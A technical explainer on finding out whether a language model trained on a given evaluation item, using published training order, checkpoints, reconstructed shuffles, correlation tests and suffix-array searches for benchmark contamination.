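# Using published training-data order to decide whether a language model saw an evaluation item, and what exposure implies for in-distribution claims

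## What a public training stream records

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Its developers start with random internal numbers, called weights, and run the network over a large body of text, called the corpus. After each portion, they adjust the weights to make the real continuation more probable. Most developers keep the corpus private, but a few publish it, along with the order in which the model was trained on it and copies of the weights saved during training. For those models, anyone with enough disk space can look up whether training included a given passage, at what point, and how many times. For other models, outsiders have to guess from the outputs, which researchers call membership inference.

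The question of whether a model saw a particular text in training comes up most often with benchmarks. If the training text contains test questions or their answers, which researchers call contamination, a good score may reflect memorized answers and be weak evidence of the skill being tested.

Suppose a researcher runs Pythia 6.9B, one of 16 models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, on a paragraph from an old novel, and the model predicts it unusually well. The paragraph may have been in the training data, or its prose may be predictable. Even when a finished model shows clear signs of having memorised a sentence, it is hard to tell whether this happened because the sentence was simple or because it recurred in training, as Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) point out in *HUBBLE*.

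EleutherAI published Pythia's data, so the researcher can check whether the model had already trained on the paragraph when the developers saved the weights under test. It is easy to confuse this question with whether the paragraph is in the corpus at all, or whether it is typical of what the model trained on.

The answers can differ because a model may not train on its whole corpus. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) reports that its corpus, a public collection of English text called the Pile, contains 334 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while each model trained on about 300 billion. The models that used the standard version therefore did not train on roughly a tenth of the Pile. A search of the Pile could find the paragraph even though Pythia 6.9B never trained on it, so Biderman and colleagues urge people to count from the reconstructed batches rather than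 the corpus.

A text is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training text, and checking whether it appears in the corpus does not settle that. A news story from this morning cannot be in an old corpus, but it may look just like thousands of stories that are. A garbled table in the corpus may resemble almost nothing else there.

### From token to checkpoint

Before training, a program cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Vocabularies differ between models, so token counts for the same text differ too. A document is one item of the corpus, such as a web page, a book or a file of code.

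Training software works on blocks of equal length, so it joins documents of varying length end to end, puts a marker token between them, and cuts the result into packed sequences. In the Hubble models of Wei and colleagues, a packed sequence holds 2,048 tokens. A long document fills several sequences, and even a short one may start near the end of one sequence and finish in the next. The model then trains on two separate fragments instead of the whole document. Wei and colleagues avoided splitting the test passages they planted in their corpus, which gave those passages a slight advantage over ordinary documents.

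A training step is one update of the model's weights, and a batch is the set of packed sequences used for that update. Pythia's full training run has 143,000 steps, each using a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens (2,097,152 tokens per batch). The training stream is all the batches in the order they were used.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights after a given step. Pythia's developers saved one before training began, ten in the first 512 steps, and then one every 1,000 steps, for 154 per model. If the researcher's paragraph first appears in the batch for step 80,400, the checkpoint from step 80,000 was saved before the model trained on it, and the one from step 81,000 was saved after. According to the technical appendix of *Learning to Read Out* (2026), the public file names of Pythia checkpoints include the step number, and those of OLMo 2, a model family from the Allen Institute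 for AI, include the training stage, step and number of tokens processed.

A pass, or epoch, is one run through the whole prepared corpus. How much text it covers depends on deduplication, the removal of exact or near copies before training. EleutherAI trained half of the Pythia models on a deduplicated Pile of 207 billion tokens, also for about 300 billion tokens, or roughly one and a half passes. By the end of training, these models had trained on every document in that version at least once and on close to half of the text twice. Each time a model trains on a document is an exposure. Some developers deliberately include favoured documents more than once, which is called upsampling.

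Counting exposures also requires a matching rule, which specifies when a piece of training text counts as the same as the evaluation item. For example, the rule could require a shared run of 13 words. An item is a member if the stream contains a match for it up to a given checkpoint, and a non-member otherwise. The claim that a model has seen an item is therefore definite only when both the rule and the checkpoint are stated.

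### Stages, branches and rollbacks

Current models go through several stages of training, each with its own data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fair example. Pretraining uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from the kinds of sources that other open models use. Midtraining adds 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and a further stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens trains the model to handle long documents. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant or a reasoner by training it on good answers to imitate, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks with checkable results.

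A search that finds no match in the pretraining data therefore leaves most of these stages unchecked, and skipping them has misled people before. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which benchmark items in a model's midtraining data made reinforcement learning with spurious rewards look as effective as reinforcement learning with true rewards.

The stream may also fork into several runs. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes running the mid-training of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 three times, for 50 billion tokens each and in three different random orders, then averaging the resulting models. For the two larger models, the team averaged four runs. The runs share the same data order before the fork. After it, training may reach an item at as many as four different steps, one in each run, and the released model is an average that doesn't correspond to any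 single run.

Large runs sometimes suffer a sudden jump in error, and engineers go back to an earlier checkpoint and resume from there. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) reports 40 rollbacks to an earlier checkpoint in the pretraining of its largest model. In a smaller model of the same family, one rollback discarded 22,124 steps. Updates on an abandoned branch do not affect the final weights, so a log of every batch the cluster processed would overstate the exposures, which should be counted only on the branch that led to the released model.

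### Two measurements

Knowing that an exposure took place is one thing, and measuring its effect is another. The usual measure starts from the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a text. For a text of *T* tokens, the average per token is

(1/*T*) × Σ ln *p*(token *t* | all earlier tokens).

The loss is the negative of the average log-probability per token, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Lower loss means better prediction. A loss of 2 nats per token corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 0.14, for each correct token. Small differences add up over a passage. A drop of 0.1 nats per token makes a 200-token paragraph e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times as probable.

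Researchers measure how well loss separates members from non-members using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member has a lower loss than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means that every member has a lower loss than every non-member.

Wei and colleagues planted questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, in a corpus of 500 billion tokens, and assigned at random how often each question appeared. On their 8-billion-parameter model, loss alone distinguished questions that appeared once from absent ones with an AUC of 0.529. The AUC rose to 0.628 for four copies, 0.857 for sixteen and 1.0 for sixty-four. A single exposure is therefore nearly undetectable in this kind of test, and for such items there is no good substitute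 for the training record.

### Levels of openness

Developers vary widely in how much of the training record they publish. For many "open" models, they release only the weights. Ettinger and colleagues cite Alibaba's Qwen 3 as a model whose developers do not reveal its pretraining or midtraining data. A researcher can download such a model and compute its loss on any paragraph, but cannot search the training data for that paragraph. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a survey of 41 model releases, found that only one of the 27 open-weight entries met its criterion for disclosing public datasets and that none gave enough information to replicate the data.

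Other developers publish the corpus as well. *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 models, recording whether the data was available separately from whether its order was reproducible. OpenLLaMA, an open imitation of Meta's LLaMA, had available data and intermediate checkpoints but no reproducible order. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) belongs at least at this level, since its developers offer every training dataset for download in reproducible versions.

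A researcher who has the corpus can check whether it contains an item and how that item compares with the rest of the data. It is harder to tell whether the model was trained on the item, though the length of the run sometimes helps. If the run was longer than one full pass, as with the deduplicated Pile, the final model was trained on every document. If the run stopped short of a full pass, as with the standard Pile, a document in the corpus has about a nine-in-ten chance of having been used, and the corpus alone cannot improve that estimate. The corpus also gives almost no information about which documents had been used by an intermediate checkpoint.

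Publishing the order and the checkpoints as well closes that gap. *LLM360 K2* (2025) released the exact training sequence of a 65-billion-parameter model, in chunks that correspond to its 140 checkpoints. A researcher who finds the chunk containing the paragraph therefore knows which checkpoints come before and after it. The precision depends on the size of the chunks. Amber, an earlier model by Liu and colleagues, has 360 chunks of about 3.5 billion tokens each, whereas Pythia's tools can print the contents of any single batch. With this access, a researcher can also compare the same model shortly before and after an exposure, which searching an unordered corpus does not allow.

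The five releases that researchers have most reason to consider differ mainly in the middle columns of this table.

| Release | Models | Training text | Order | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 16, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters | The Pile, standard and deduplicated, already in tokens | Yes; a script reproduces every batch | 154 per model |
| OLMo 2 | 7, 13 and 32 billion | Full pretraining and mid-training data | No separate item in the release list; training code is public | Thousands |
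| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | The mix for every stage, plus larger source pools | No separate item in the release list; training code is public | All intermediate ones, from every stage |
| Hubble | 1 and 8 billion, with and without planted texts | Full corpus and all planted texts | Fixed shuffle from a public training library | Public |
| K2-Horizon | Six, from 0.9 to 375 billion | The team's own web and synthetic data, without the third-party and multilingual parts | None in the release list | 380 across the six models |

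If the order column is empty, public code and data may still be enough to rebuild the order. The training-text column also needs careful reading, because a release can include more than one dataset. Olmo 3 includes a source pool of 9 trillion tokens and the mix of about 6 trillion that the developers prepared from it for pretraining. The mix leaves out much of the pool and can repeat documents from it, so finding an item in the pool does not show whether it is in the mix or how many times it appears there.

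The published training data for K2-Horizon is incomplete, although MBZUAI (2026) described every model as "fully open" at the September launch, with weights, code, training data and methodology. According to the technical report, the team does not redistribute the multilingual text or the third-party datasets, and for the later stages it mostly offers programs that can regenerate the data. The third-party datasets account for about 9.4 trillion tokens of the material prepared for pretraining. Anyone can download many of them from their original publishers, but the team deleted documents that matched its benchmarks before training, so a search of the originals could find a test question that was never in the training data.

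Even with a complete release, readers must place some trust in the developer, since the published order is the developer's own account of the run. Repeating the run does not prove the account, because hardware can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and makes the repeated weights drift away from the published ones. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), researchers at Gensyn fix the order of all these operations, so an outsider can replay any single training step on one ordinary machine and compare the result with the published run bit for bit. The comparison would fail if the developers had added undisclosed data at that step.

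Developers at any level of openness rarely report whether their training data contains a particular benchmark. All 14 of the open-source or reproducible entries in *What Carries Forward?* provided enough information to replicate their data, but none met the survey's standard for reporting overlap between training text and test sets. Anyone who wants to know whether a given test item was in the training data usually has to search for it themselves.

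## Reconstructing the order in which a model saw its data

Before the first step, the training program usually uses the tokenised corpus, the sequence length and a seed (a number that fixes the output of a random-number generator) to calculate which tokens go into which batch. Anyone with the same inputs and code can repeat this short calculation and get the same batches. For Pythia, EleutherAI has also published the resulting order, so a researcher can either recompute it or read it from a file.

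### From documents to batches in Pythia

EleutherAI trained Pythia with its own GPT-NeoX library, which stores a tokenised corpus as two files. One contains the tokens of every document, end to end, and the other contains each document's length and position. The README in Pythia's GitHub repository, as copied by the software index Ecosyste.ms in March 2025, recommends downloading these files instead of tokenising the Pile again, to be sure of getting the same data order. It also gives a checksum for confirming that the download is intact.

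The loader leaves both files unchanged and builds three lists, called index maps, that record how to read them. The document index lists the documents in shuffled order. The sample index records where each packed sequence begins, and the shuffle index puts the packed sequences in a separate random order.

The code descends from NVIDIA's Megatron library, whose documentation gives a small example on its *datasets package* page. The sequences are 1,024 tokens long, and the loader goes through five documents, numbered 5 to 9, three times. The document index begins 8, 8, 9, 6, 7, 5, 8. Document 8 is 1,536 tokens long, so its first copy fills sequence 0 and half of sequence 1. The shuffle index begins 4, 0, 2, 6, 1, so the model trains on sequence 4 first, then on sequence 0, which holds the beginning of document 8. Sequence 2 comes next and lies entirely within the second copy of that document.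 The model reaches the rest of the first copy, in sequence 1, only after sequence 6.

Pythia's sequences are 2,048 tokens long, but the files store 2,049 tokens for each because the model reads tokens 1 to 2,048 and tries to predict tokens 2 to 2,049. In EleutherAI's *gpt2_dataset.py* (2024), a later version of the loader, each sequence begins with the last token of the one before it. Sequences therefore start 2,048 tokens apart, and no token is skipped as a prediction target where two sequences meet.

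A Pythia run trains for 143,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences, for a total of 146,432,000 sequences. The standard Pile contains more than that. The shuffle files in EleutherAI's *Pile Preshuffled Seeds*, a set of index maps for repeat runs with other seeds, are 649 megabytes each, or about 162 million entries at four bytes per entry. A run reads only the first 146,432,000 entries, so a standard Pythia model never trains on about a tenth of the Pile. Because the order is shuffled, the unused sequences are scattered through the whole corpus, and identifying them requires the shuffle index.

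### A worked lookup

Suppose the researcher's paragraph is 200 tokens long and comes from a novel in the standard Pile. The novel is at position 77,600,000 in the document index, the documents before it total 123,456,786,000 tokens, and the paragraph begins 3,000 tokens into the book. These positions are invented, but the divisors are Pythia's. All counts start from zero except the training step.

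| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Position among the shuffled documents | 123,456,786,000 + 3,000 | Token 123,456,789,000 |
| Packed sequence | Divide by 2,048 | Sequence 60,281,635, from its token 520 |
| Place in the training order | Find 60,281,635 in the shuffle index | Place 82,329,000 |
| Batch | Divide by 1,024 | Batch 80,399, row 424 |
| Training step | Add 1 | Step 80,400 |
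| First checkpoint after the exposure | Round up to a multiple of 1,000 | Checkpoint 81,000 |

The paragraph ends at token 719 of its sequence, so the model trained on all of it at once. If it had begun at token 1,950, about half of it would have fallen into sequence 60,281,636, which the shuffle could have put anywhere. If that sequence had been put at place 12,500,000, for example, it would have been in batch 12,207, and the model would have trained on the end of the paragraph about 68,000 steps before the beginning. If the shuffle had put the sequence containing the whole paragraph at place 150,000,000, training would have stopped before reaching it.

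Researchers can skip the first half of this work by using EleutherAI's preshuffled files, which store the packed sequences in training order, so a sequence's row number gives its position. The Hugging Face user pietrolesci has converted the deduplicated version into 143 files of 1,024,000 sequences each, one for every 1,000 training steps, and added a column with the batch number. The first file contains batches 0 to 999, and the model had trained on all of them by checkpoint 1,000. Batch 1,000 is in the second file, and checkpoint 2,000 is the first checkpoint saved after the model trained on it. Researchers can query these files online without downloading them.

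Rounding up to a multiple of 1,000 gives too late a checkpoint for the earliest batches, because Pythia also has checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. For example, rounding up gives step 1,000 for batch 300, but the model had already trained on that batch by the checkpoint at step 512.

In the original "v0" release of Pythia, some checkpoint labels don't match the number of updates. According to the README, EleutherAI trained three of the sizes with batches twice as large, for 71,500 steps, and later renamed their checkpoints to match the others. The checkpoint labelled step 1,000 in those sizes is therefore from step 500. It had trained on the same number of tokens as any other checkpoint with that label, so counting tokens is safer there than counting updates.

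### Recomputing the order for OLMo

The Allen Institute published data-order files for the original OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and the README of the OLMo repository on GitHub lists them. The release lists for OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 include no such files, so researchers have to compute the order for those models themselves. *Datasets and Data loading*, a guide to the Allen Institute's training library OLMo-core, describes the inputs to that calculation. Developers store the tokenised corpus as a list of files, each a plain array of token numbers with a special token at the end of every document. The simplest loader joins the documents and cuts them into sequences of equal length. In the guide's example of a custom loader, the program seeds its random generator with a base seed plus the pass number, so each pass has its own order. To resume an interrupted run, the loader needs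 only the seed, the pass number and the number of batches already processed.

An imaginary run uses sequences of 4,096 tokens, batches of 1,024 sequences and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The paragraph begins at token 409,800,000 of the second file in the list. A function in OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.data.utils* records where each document in a file starts and ends, which helps locate that position. Dividing by 4,096 puts the paragraph in sequence 100,048 of its file. If the first file holds exactly 2,000,000 sequences, that sequence is number 2,100,048 in the whole list.

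The researcher then runs the developers' shuffle with the seed for the first pass and looks for 2,100,048 in the output. If it is at place 5,376,500, dividing by 1,024 and rounding down gives batch 5,250, which the model used at step 5,251. Checkpoint 6,000 is the first one saved after that. A second pass would need a new shuffle with the next seed, and its step numbers would continue from the end of the first pass.

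Reconstructing the training order can be difficult even for specialists. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, needed the order for several OLMo models to run a statistical test. They thank two people, including the OLMo developer Pete Walsh, for help in reconstructing the data. For OLMo-1.7, they could use only the first pass through the data because the order of the second was not available.

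### What breaks the calculation

A small error in the inputs produces an order that looks as plausible as the right one. If the researcher's list has an extra file at the front, every later sequence gets a different number. The list to be shuffled is also longer, so the same seed puts it in a different order. A wrong sequence length also changes the order, and it moves the cuts between sequences. The program gives no error message in either case, because it can't check its result against the order the developers used.

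The way the loader fills its sequences also affects what the model sees. The OLMo-core guide describes alternatives to joining and cutting documents. One fits whole documents into sequences with as little empty space as possible. Developers can choose to discard the excess from documents that are too long, so some text in the corpus may never reach the model. Another method cuts documents into chunks and alternates chunks from different documents within a sequence. A search of those sequences for a run of 13 words would miss it wherever a chunk ends partway through the run.

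Filters that run during loading are easy to overlook because they leave the files unchanged. In one of its packing modes, EleutherAI's 2024 loader skips documents in which no token counts towards the loss and, if the settings forbid splitting, documents longer than the sequence length. Each skipped document moves all later text forward, so an order rebuilt without the filter is correct only up to the first skipped document, and the error grows with each one after that.

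Loader code also changes over time. NVIDIA's loader has a setting that corrects the proportions when it mixes several datasets, but NVIDIA leaves it off by default so that newer versions keep the old sample order. The Pythia README specifies version 1.0 of GPT-NeoX, and the version matters because the 2024 loader shuffles the documents of all passes together, which can put two copies of a document side by side, as in NVIDIA's example. Kuditipudi and colleagues instead describe the passes of the deduplicated Pythia models as separately shuffled, and Biderman and colleagues suggest comparing models from just before and just after the boundary between passes, which assumes that such a boundary exists. These descriptions and the 2024 loader cannot both match the same run, so the published batches are a better guide than the later code.

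If a model was trained in several stages, the researcher has to repeat the reconstruction for each one, since every stage has its own files and shuffle. A checkpoint's step number is of little use until the researcher knows which stage it belongs to and whether the count restarted.

### Reported errors in the Pythia files

Reading a published order avoids most of these problems, but the files can have their own defects. According to the README, an end-of-document token separates the documents in Pythia's sequences. markschoene reported in issue 175 on the Pythia GitHub repository (*No EOD Tokens in EleutherAI/pile-deduped-pythia-preshuffled*) that the preshuffled deduplicated Pile has no such tokens. The end-of-document token's ID is 0, but the smallest ID markschoene found was 2, both with EleutherAI's tool for printing batches and during a training run on the files. pietrolesci had noticed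 the same thing in a small sample and asked about it on the dataset's Hugging Face page (*Sequence "packing" logic*).

Without separators, a search can find a "match" that joins the last words of one document to the first words of the next. The missing separators could also affect the reconstructed order. If the real run included them, each took up a token position, so the boundaries between sequences fell at different points than in the published files. If it did not, the models never trained on the separator token. markschoene points out that this causes problems when evaluating the models on text that contains the token, and a loss measured after an unfamiliar token is a poor basis for comparing texts.

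Indexing also seems to have confused some users. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / EleutherAI/pythia issues and pull requests*, a copy of the repository's issue list, includes a proposal to correct the batch tool's documentation on how the data is indexed (number 176, still open at the time of the copy). Other users asked whether the data had been shuffled, how to replicate the order, and how to tell which sequences in the deduplicated run were repeats. An error of one batch rarely matters when checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, but for an item in batch 999 or 1,000 it changes which checkpoint counts as the first to have trained on the item.

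### Testing an order against the model's weights

A checksum shows that a file is intact, and a calculation shows what the order should have been, but neither shows that the released model was trained in that order. Kuditipudi and colleagues devised a test that can show this, though they designed it to let developers prove that someone else's model derives from theirs.

The test relies on the fact that later training examples tend to leave a stronger trace in a model than earlier ones. If the order is the true one, the model should give slightly higher probabilities to texts near the end of it. The researchers take *n* training texts, compute the model's log-likelihood for each, and rank the texts by this number. They rank them again by training step and compare the two rankings with Spearman's correlation coefficient. When there are no ties, this is

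ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a text's two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

Some texts are much easier to predict than others, and this variation can drown the signal. Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore also compute the log-likelihoods under a reference model that had nothing to do with the order, and subtract them. The best reference is a similar model that trained on nearly the same data in a different order. With 20 million tokens of text, the test of Pythia 6.9B deduped gave a p-value of 0.21 without a reference, 0.0079 with Meta's Llama 3 8B, and 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with the standard Pythia 6.9B. (The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this high if the model had no connection with the order.)

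The p-value is exact because the developers shuffled the data. Four texts, for example, can come in 24 orders, and shuffling makes each order equally likely. If the model is independent of the shuffle, the true order has a 1 in 24 chance of giving the highest correlation, whatever the texts are about and however the model works. With many texts, researchers can compare the true order with a large number of random ones, or use a known formula for how ρ varies by chance. The argument fails without shuffling. If a developer had put the simplest texts last, any competent model would give higher probabilities to the later texts, even if it had never trained on them.

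The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but the test can detect them because it uses so many texts. Most of the Pythia tests used 100,000 passages of 64 tokens. With that many passages, a correlation of about 0.018 is enough for a p-value of 10⁻⁸. To check for false alarms, the researchers tested six models that had trained on neither Pythia order, and every p-value was above 0.1.

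They then tested 41 models, 29 derived from Pythia and 12 from OLMo. Other people had trained most of these models further. The abstract reports a p-value of at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases, though the detailed results show seven exceptions. Four are Pythia models of the smallest size tested, around 1.4 billion parameters. The later training had badly damaged three of these, raising their loss on the original data from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6, and their p-values were 0.027 or higher. The other three exceptions are OLMo models with p-values between 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which would be strong evidence by most standards. Two of them derive from OLMo-1.7, for which the team had the data order for only the first pass.

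The trace of the data order survives a good deal of later training, including further pretraining. When the researchers tested the step-140,000 checkpoint of Pythia 6.9B deduped against the order of the data it had trained on by step 70,000, the p-value was still 2.2 × 10⁻⁶⁶.

### The case of Pythia 2.8B deduped

When Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the Pythia models themselves, one of them matched the wrong order.

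| Model | p-value for the standard order | p-value for the deduplicated order |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B deduped | 0.96 | 5.4 × 10⁻²³ |
| Pythia 2.8B | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶² | 0.35 |
| Pythia 2.8B deduped | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.91 |
| Pythia 2.8B deduped, v0 release | 0.73 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷⁹ |
| Pythia 12B deduped | 0.93 | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁸ |

The model that EleutherAI published as Pythia 2.8B deduped has no detectable connection with the deduplicated order (p = 0.91) and a very strong one with the standard order. The high p-value would mean little by itself, since a weak test can miss a real connection, but the same test easily detected the connection for both smaller and larger deduplicated models. Researchers often use this model to study how training unfolds, so the labelling mistake may have affected published work. Anyone who looked up an item in the deduplicated order would have compared checkpoints around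 a step when the model was most likely training on something else.

*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, an undated post on a personal website, approached the question by retraining from the published checkpoint 0. Its author used the original software to train on each version of the Pile, then measured how far the resulting weights were from the published ones. In every configuration that tried both versions, the standard Pile gave closer weights. With 16 GPUs, for example, the distance was 2.36 for the standard Pile and 2.63 for the deduplicated one. As a control, the author repeated the experiment with Pythia 70M deduped, which nobody suspects of a mix-up. In that case the deduplicated Pile gave closer weights, with a distance of 113 after 1,000 steps, compared with 122 for the standard Pile.

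The author calls this convincing but not conclusive. None of the runs reproduced the published weights exactly, and the number of processors also affected the results. The author used 16, while EleutherAI used 64 for the original run. Cutting the 16 to 8 raised the distance for the standard Pile from 2.36 to 2.72, a larger difference than the one between the two datasets.

A side experiment raises a further doubt about the method. The author trained the 70M model for 128 steps on the deduplicated Pile in three different orders. Two runs ended at similar distances from the published weights (3.89 and 3.93), even though their batches differed. The third ended at 5.14, slightly further away than a run on the wrong dataset (5.06). Distance between weights is therefore a poor guide to data order, and it may not be able to separate the effect of the dataset from that of the order. The correlation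 test is stronger evidence, and the retraining adds some independent support.

Neither method can show whether EleutherAI trained the model on the wrong data or uploaded the right model under the wrong name. Either way, the researcher should use the standard order for this model when doing a lookup.

The same post describes faults in the checkpoint files of the standard Pythia 2.8B. In two of the available file formats, every checkpoint contained the same weights, which were nearly identical to those of the finished deduplicated model. In another format, each checkpoint was a copy of the deduplicated model's checkpoint from the same step. A researcher using the first two formats to compare checkpoints before and after an exposure could have found no change because both files held the same weights. EleutherAI was fixing the files at the time of the post. The faults may also affect the table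 above. If Kuditipudi and colleagues downloaded one of the faulty files, the rows for Pythia 2.8B and Pythia 2.8B deduped come from almost the same weights, which would explain why the p-values are so similar.

### From a whole run to a single item

A very low p-value is strong evidence that a model derives from a particular run, but the published order could still contain errors that affect a lookup. Spearman's coefficient depends only on ranks, so if every batch number in the published order were 1,000 too high, the p-value would stay the same while every lookup would point to the wrong checkpoint. Mixing up a few dozen of the 143,000 batches would barely change the result either. The test is good at detecting a wrong dataset or a wrong shuffle, but almost insensitive to the indexing mistakes that users of the Pythia repository have worried about.

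The method is even less useful for deciding whether a model trained on one particular test question. The p-value for Pythia 2.8B deduped corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.05. If the scatter is approximately bell-shaped, the later of two training texts has the higher score (log-likelihood minus that of the reference model) about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. We can be nearly certain about the run only because the method combines this small advantage across a hundred thousand texts.

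The test also compares training texts only with one another. A question the model never trained on has no place in the order, so the test has no position to correlate with its likelihood.

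## Searching the training data for an evaluation item

A researcher can convert a corpus position into a training step with a few divisions, but must find the position first. For a paragraph from a known novel, that means finding the book in the corpus. A test question is harder to find because nobody knows which web pages copied it or how much they changed it, so the researcher has to search the whole corpus.

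The researcher first chooses how to put the item and the corpus into a standard form, which part of the item to look for, and which matching rule to use. The researcher then queries an index, reads the hits in context, and works out the training step for each one. Different initial choices can reverse the answer for the same question and corpus.

### Preparing the item

Normalisation removes differences that don't matter, such as capitals and line breaks. *DsDm* (2024), a study of how to select training data, converts both texts to lower case and deletes all whitespace before comparing them. A search that compares tokens can miss an almost identical copy, because tokenisers often split a word differently depending on its capitals or the space before it.

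An evaluation item may have a question, an answer and a passage to read. The passage often comes from a public source such as Wikipedia, so the corpus may contain it without the question. Answers are often a single word or number, which will match many unrelated documents. The question is usually the most distinctive part of the item.

*DsDm* counts a test example as leaked only if its context and its continuation both occur in the same training document, though they need not be next to each other. Under this rule, the study found six leaked examples from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, in the large web corpus C4. It found none from three other test sets.

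Searching for the wrong part of an evaluation item can miss the overlap that matters. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a dataset whose developers held out some "families" of examples for evaluation. None of the 114,321 evaluation rows appeared word for word in the training rows, and no family appeared in both sets. But every evaluation row was built on a phrase that also occurred in training, and the label depended on that phrase. The project's overlap file had recorded this from the start, but people looked only at the two fields that were zero.

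### Counting a phrase with a suffix array

Scanning hundreds of billions of tokens for every query would take too long. One alternative is to count every n-gram (a run of *n* consecutive tokens) in advance and store the counts in a table, but its size grows very quickly with *n*. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the table for *n* = 5 alone would be 28 terabytes, according to *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024). The paper's search engine, also called infini-gram, uses a suffix array instead, so it can count phrases of any length.

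A suffix is the part of a text from some position to the end. A suffix array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes, in alphabetical order of the suffixes themselves. This is the array for the toy string "aabaca", counting from zero:

| Place in the array | Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | a |
| 1 | 0 | aabaca |
| 2 | 1 | abaca |
| 3 | 3 | aca |
| 4 | 2 | baca |
| 5 | 4 | ca |

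Alphabetical order puts all the suffixes that begin with the same phrase next to each other, so the program only has to find the first and last to count them. For "a", the first is at place 0 and the last is at place 3, so the string contains "a" four times. For "ab", both are at place 2, so "ab" occurs once.

The program finds each end by binary search. It compares the phrase with the entry in the middle of the array, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. Counting a phrase of *L* tokens in a corpus of *N* tokens takes time proportional to *L* + log *N*. The infini-gram version of the Pile has 380 billion tokens, so about 39 halvings are enough.

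The index takes seven bytes per token (two for the token and five for its entry in the array), or about 2.7 terabytes for the Pile. It stays on disk, and counting a phrase in the 1.4-trillion-token corpus takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The team has also indexed Dolma, the Allen Institute's corpus for its early OLMo models.

The engine can also return the position of every occurrence, so the researcher can open each document and find its training step. These positions depend on the tokeniser, so if the index uses Llama 2's tokens, for example, the researcher has to find the same document in Pythia's files and locate the phrase again in Pythia's tokens.

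Suppose a search of the standard Pile finds a test question in three documents. The reconstructed order puts the first at step 12,208 and the second at step 80,400, while the third is in the 10% of the corpus that Pythia never used. The checkpoint from step 80,000 had therefore been trained on the question once and the final model twice, even though the search found three copies.

Indexing the packed sequences in training order would give the training step more directly and leave out text that training never used, but it would miss any copy that packing had split between two sequences. A corpus index finds those copies, so searching the corpus first and then checking for splits is safer.

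### The main matching rules

Most rules compare n-grams. In the formulas below, *e* is the evaluation item, *D* is the whole training text, *d* is a single document, and G(*x*) is the set of distinct n-grams in *x*.

| Rule | The item is a member if |
|---|---|
| Exact substring | count(*e* in *D*) > 0 |
| Any shared n-gram | G(*e*) ∩ G(*D*) is not empty |
| Fraction found | \|G(*e*) ∩ G(*D*)\| / \|G(*e*)\| ≥ a threshold |
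| Near-duplicate | \|G(*e*) ∩ G(*d*)\| / \|G(*e*) ∪ G(*d*)\| ≥ a threshold, for some *d* |

The exact rule misses a copy if one word is different. The shared n-gram rule can still catch that copy, because it needs only one matching run of *n* tokens. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) report in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* that Llama 3's developers used runs of 8 tokens, while GPT-4's used runs of 50 characters.

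Short runs of tokens match by accident in a large corpus. "Infini-gram: Scaling Unbounded n-gram Language Models to a Trillion Tokens" took held-out documents from the Pile and measured, for each token, the longest run just before it that also occurred in the Pile's training set. The run was at least four tokens long for over 90% of tokens, and the median was six, even after training documents that overlapped heavily with the held-out ones had been removed. A rule that accepts any shared run of five tokens would therefore count almost any paragraph of ordinary English as part of the training data.

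Requiring a minimum fraction of the item to match reduces the effect of one common phrase. *ToolFlow* (2024), a study of training data for models that use software tools, uses a version of this rule from Llama 2. It marks a token as contaminated if it belongs to a shared run of more than 10 tokens, and it counts a tool description as leaked if more than 10% of its tokens are contaminated. The matching runs may come from different documents, though, so a high fraction doesn't prove that any one document resembles the item.

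Another way to keep common phrases from raising false alarms is to ignore them. Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSynt/MT*, searched English web text for runs of 8 to 13 tokens from benchmarks, and counted a match as contamination only if it occurred fewer than 10 times in the corpus. But this rule would also miss a test question that had spread to ten or more web pages, the kind of item a model is most likely to have memorised.

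The near-duplicate rule in the table uses Jaccard similarity, the number of n-grams that two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. Comparing every pair of texts would be too slow, so large searches usually estimate the similarity with MinHash, which compares short numerical summaries of the texts.

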